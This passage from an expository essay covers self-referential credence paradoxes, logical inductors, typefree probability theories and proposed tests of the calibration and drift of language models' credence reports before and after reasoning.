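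Reflection also fails at every exact value. Let L now be the claim that tomorrow's credence in L will be below 0.5. If we suppose that tomorrow's credence will be 0.5, L is false, so today's credence should be 0 rather than 0.5. If we suppose that it will be 0.4, L is true, so today's credence should be 1. Using a sharp threshold instead of an exact value doesn't help, because L is false whenever tomorrow's credence is at least 0.5. The present self can do better than the later one here because the supposition reveals something that the later self can't use when it forms its credence. Reflection toward a modest agent failed for a similar reason.

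On the market, a share in L pays $1 if its price on a given day is below 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. Traders must adjust their trades continuously as the price changes. One that buys a share at 49.9 cents, sells a share at 50.1 cents and changes smoothly in between will do nothing at 50 cents, whereas one that switched abruptly at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of L_n, the version of L about day n, approaches 50 cents on day n, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 50 cents it is on. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents, and to any efficient trader it looks 80% likely to be below 80 cents.

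A gradual threshold avoids this problem. Suppose the weight starts to rise at 49% and reaches 1 at 49.5%. A later price just above or just below 50% has full weight, so the weighting gives no information about whether L is true. The present credence in L stays at about 50%, which is above the required 49%. Now suppose the weight starts to rise at 50% and reaches 1 at 51%. L is false in every case that has any weight, but a later price of 50.001% has a weight of only 0.001. Both sides of the self-trust formula are then close to zero, and the formula still holds.

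The opponent who made it snow exactly when the forecast was below 50% used the same trick. If the forecasts are split sharply at 50%, both groups are badly wrong. The calibration theorem for logical inductors also uses gradual thresholds, so it counts forecasts just above and just below 50% together. Among those forecasts, the share of true sentences repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 50%.

A researcher could give a language model a sentence about its own stated credence: "The number you state for this sentence will be below 50%." A model that always states the same number is wrong by at least 50 points, and its best possible Brier score is 0.25, which it gets by stating exactly 50%. But if the model's stated number varies and falls below 50% in half of its runs, a token credence of 0.5, measured with a separate prompt, is exactly right. The paradox arises only when a credence is about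 itself, and here the token credence is about the stated number.

### Open intervals and typefree probability

In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), MIRI had announced an earlier result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI called it a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936, by which a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth. Christiano and his co-authors showed that a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences can satisfy this principle for all fractions a and b:

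if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The principle implies that P(L) is exactly one half, because any other value leads to a contradiction. If P(L) were below one half, the reasoner would be certain of that, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above one half, the reasoner would be certain of that too, so P(L) would be 0. At one half, the reasoner is certain that P(L) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but certainty about each such range doesn't make it certain of the exact value. It gives a probability of one half to P(L) being below one half. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, it would also apply to the range from 0.5 to 0.5, so the reasoner would know the exact value and one half would lead to a contradiction too.

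Unlike a logical inductor's, this self-knowledge has no margin of error that shrinks over time. However, the original proof shows only that such probabilities exist; it gives no method for finding them. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* reports a distribution that a program can approach through successive guesses. A logical inductor has actual prices every day, and they change in ways it can anticipate and trust.

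Philosophers have approached the problem with axioms. A theory of probability is typefree if its probability symbol can apply to sentences that contain that symbol. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, start with the ordinary rules for finite sums of probabilities and add a rule that whatever the theory proves has probability 1. They show that adding Miller's principle, the same-time version of Reflection, makes the theory inconsistent.

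Their proof uses a sentence λ that is true exactly when its own probability is below 1. Suppose there is some chance that λ has probability 1. Conditional on λ having probability 1, Miller's principle gives λ probability 1, but λ would then be false. So there is no chance that λ has probability 1. It follows that there is no chance that λ is false, so λ has probability 1. Since the theory has proven this, it must give probability 1 to the claim that λ has probability 1, but it has already given that claim probability 0.

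Unlike Christensen's counterexample to the same principle, this proof needs only arithmetic. Cieśliński and colleagues add that it counts against Reflection over time, since someone who learns nothing between now and later may have the same credences at both times. They also find that the theory can't include the axiom that anyone certain of something is certain of being certain. But the reasoner must be certain of the theory's axioms, and they point out that this introspection principle could still hold for a reasoner who isn't certain that it does.

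Another approach is to leave some sentences without an exact probability. In *How to express self-referential probability* (2015), Catrin Campbell-Moore adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, under which some sentences are neither true nor false. A problem sentence may then get only bounds, such as "at least 0 and at most 1". These bounds avoid the contradiction but are much less informative than Christiano's answer of one half.

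### How far the guarantees reach

All of the theorems about logical inductors concern what happens eventually. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited money in a limited time. So no finite set of test questions can show whether a system meets the logical induction criterion.

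Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate in advance how long to wait. Such a program would give, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. With it, we could find out whether any sentence was provable. We would search for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins after the calculated days. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually fail a check. But no general method can tell which sentences are provable.

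The algorithm is also impractical. It finds patterns by running through every possible efficient trader, and nobody can direct it to work on one question, such as whether 8,633 is prime. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a version limited to simpler traders and a narrow subject might work in practice, but they don't test this.

No known proof shows that a trained language model is a logical inductor or has any of these kinds of self-knowledge. One obstacle is that a logical inductor learns from a prover that makes no mistakes, while a model's written reasoning can contain errors. The drift that He and colleagues found in written reasoning suggests that a model's later credence may be worse than its earlier one.

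### A standard for reports before and after reasoning

We shouldn't blame a model for stating a credence of 0.6 before it has factored 8,633, or treat the later fall to 0 as incoherence. The theory suggests that a simple program shouldn't be able to predict the direction of such changes with little computation, even though someone who knew every logical fact could.

An average over all the questions can hide predictable changes in credence. For example, 1,061 of the 3,600 four-digit numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are prime. A model that gives each of them a 29% chance of being prime before calculating, and then calculates correctly, will be calibrated and show almost no average drift. But 1,200 of these numbers are divisible by 3, which the model could check by adding up the digits. Its credence will always fall to 0 for those and rise to an average of 44% for the other 2,400. A model that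 can add up digits quickly should do this check before it states a credence.

A researcher could test this by training a small predictor to estimate, from a question and the model's first credence, how the credence will change after reasoning. If the predictor beats a forecast of "no change" on new questions, the model's first credences missed some usable information. The predictor should use far less computation than the reasoning does, because a program that solved every problem could predict every change. As in other tests of drift, the researcher also has to correct for noise in the first measurement.

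Self-trust is a reasonable requirement only if the model's reasoning is reliable. Suppose a model's stated credence in an answer is only 70%, conditional on its credence rising above 90% after it works through the problem. A logical inductor would eventually stop discounting its later credences in this way. For a language model, the 70% may be correct, and we can test it by checking how often the model's answers are right when it ends up above 90%.

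Questions about a model's own credence should allow for a margin. If a model says its credence is between 55% and 65%, it is fair to mark that answer wrong when the measured credence is 80%. But when the measured credence is 64.9%, even a logical inductor might get the question wrong, because the value is so close to the cutoff.
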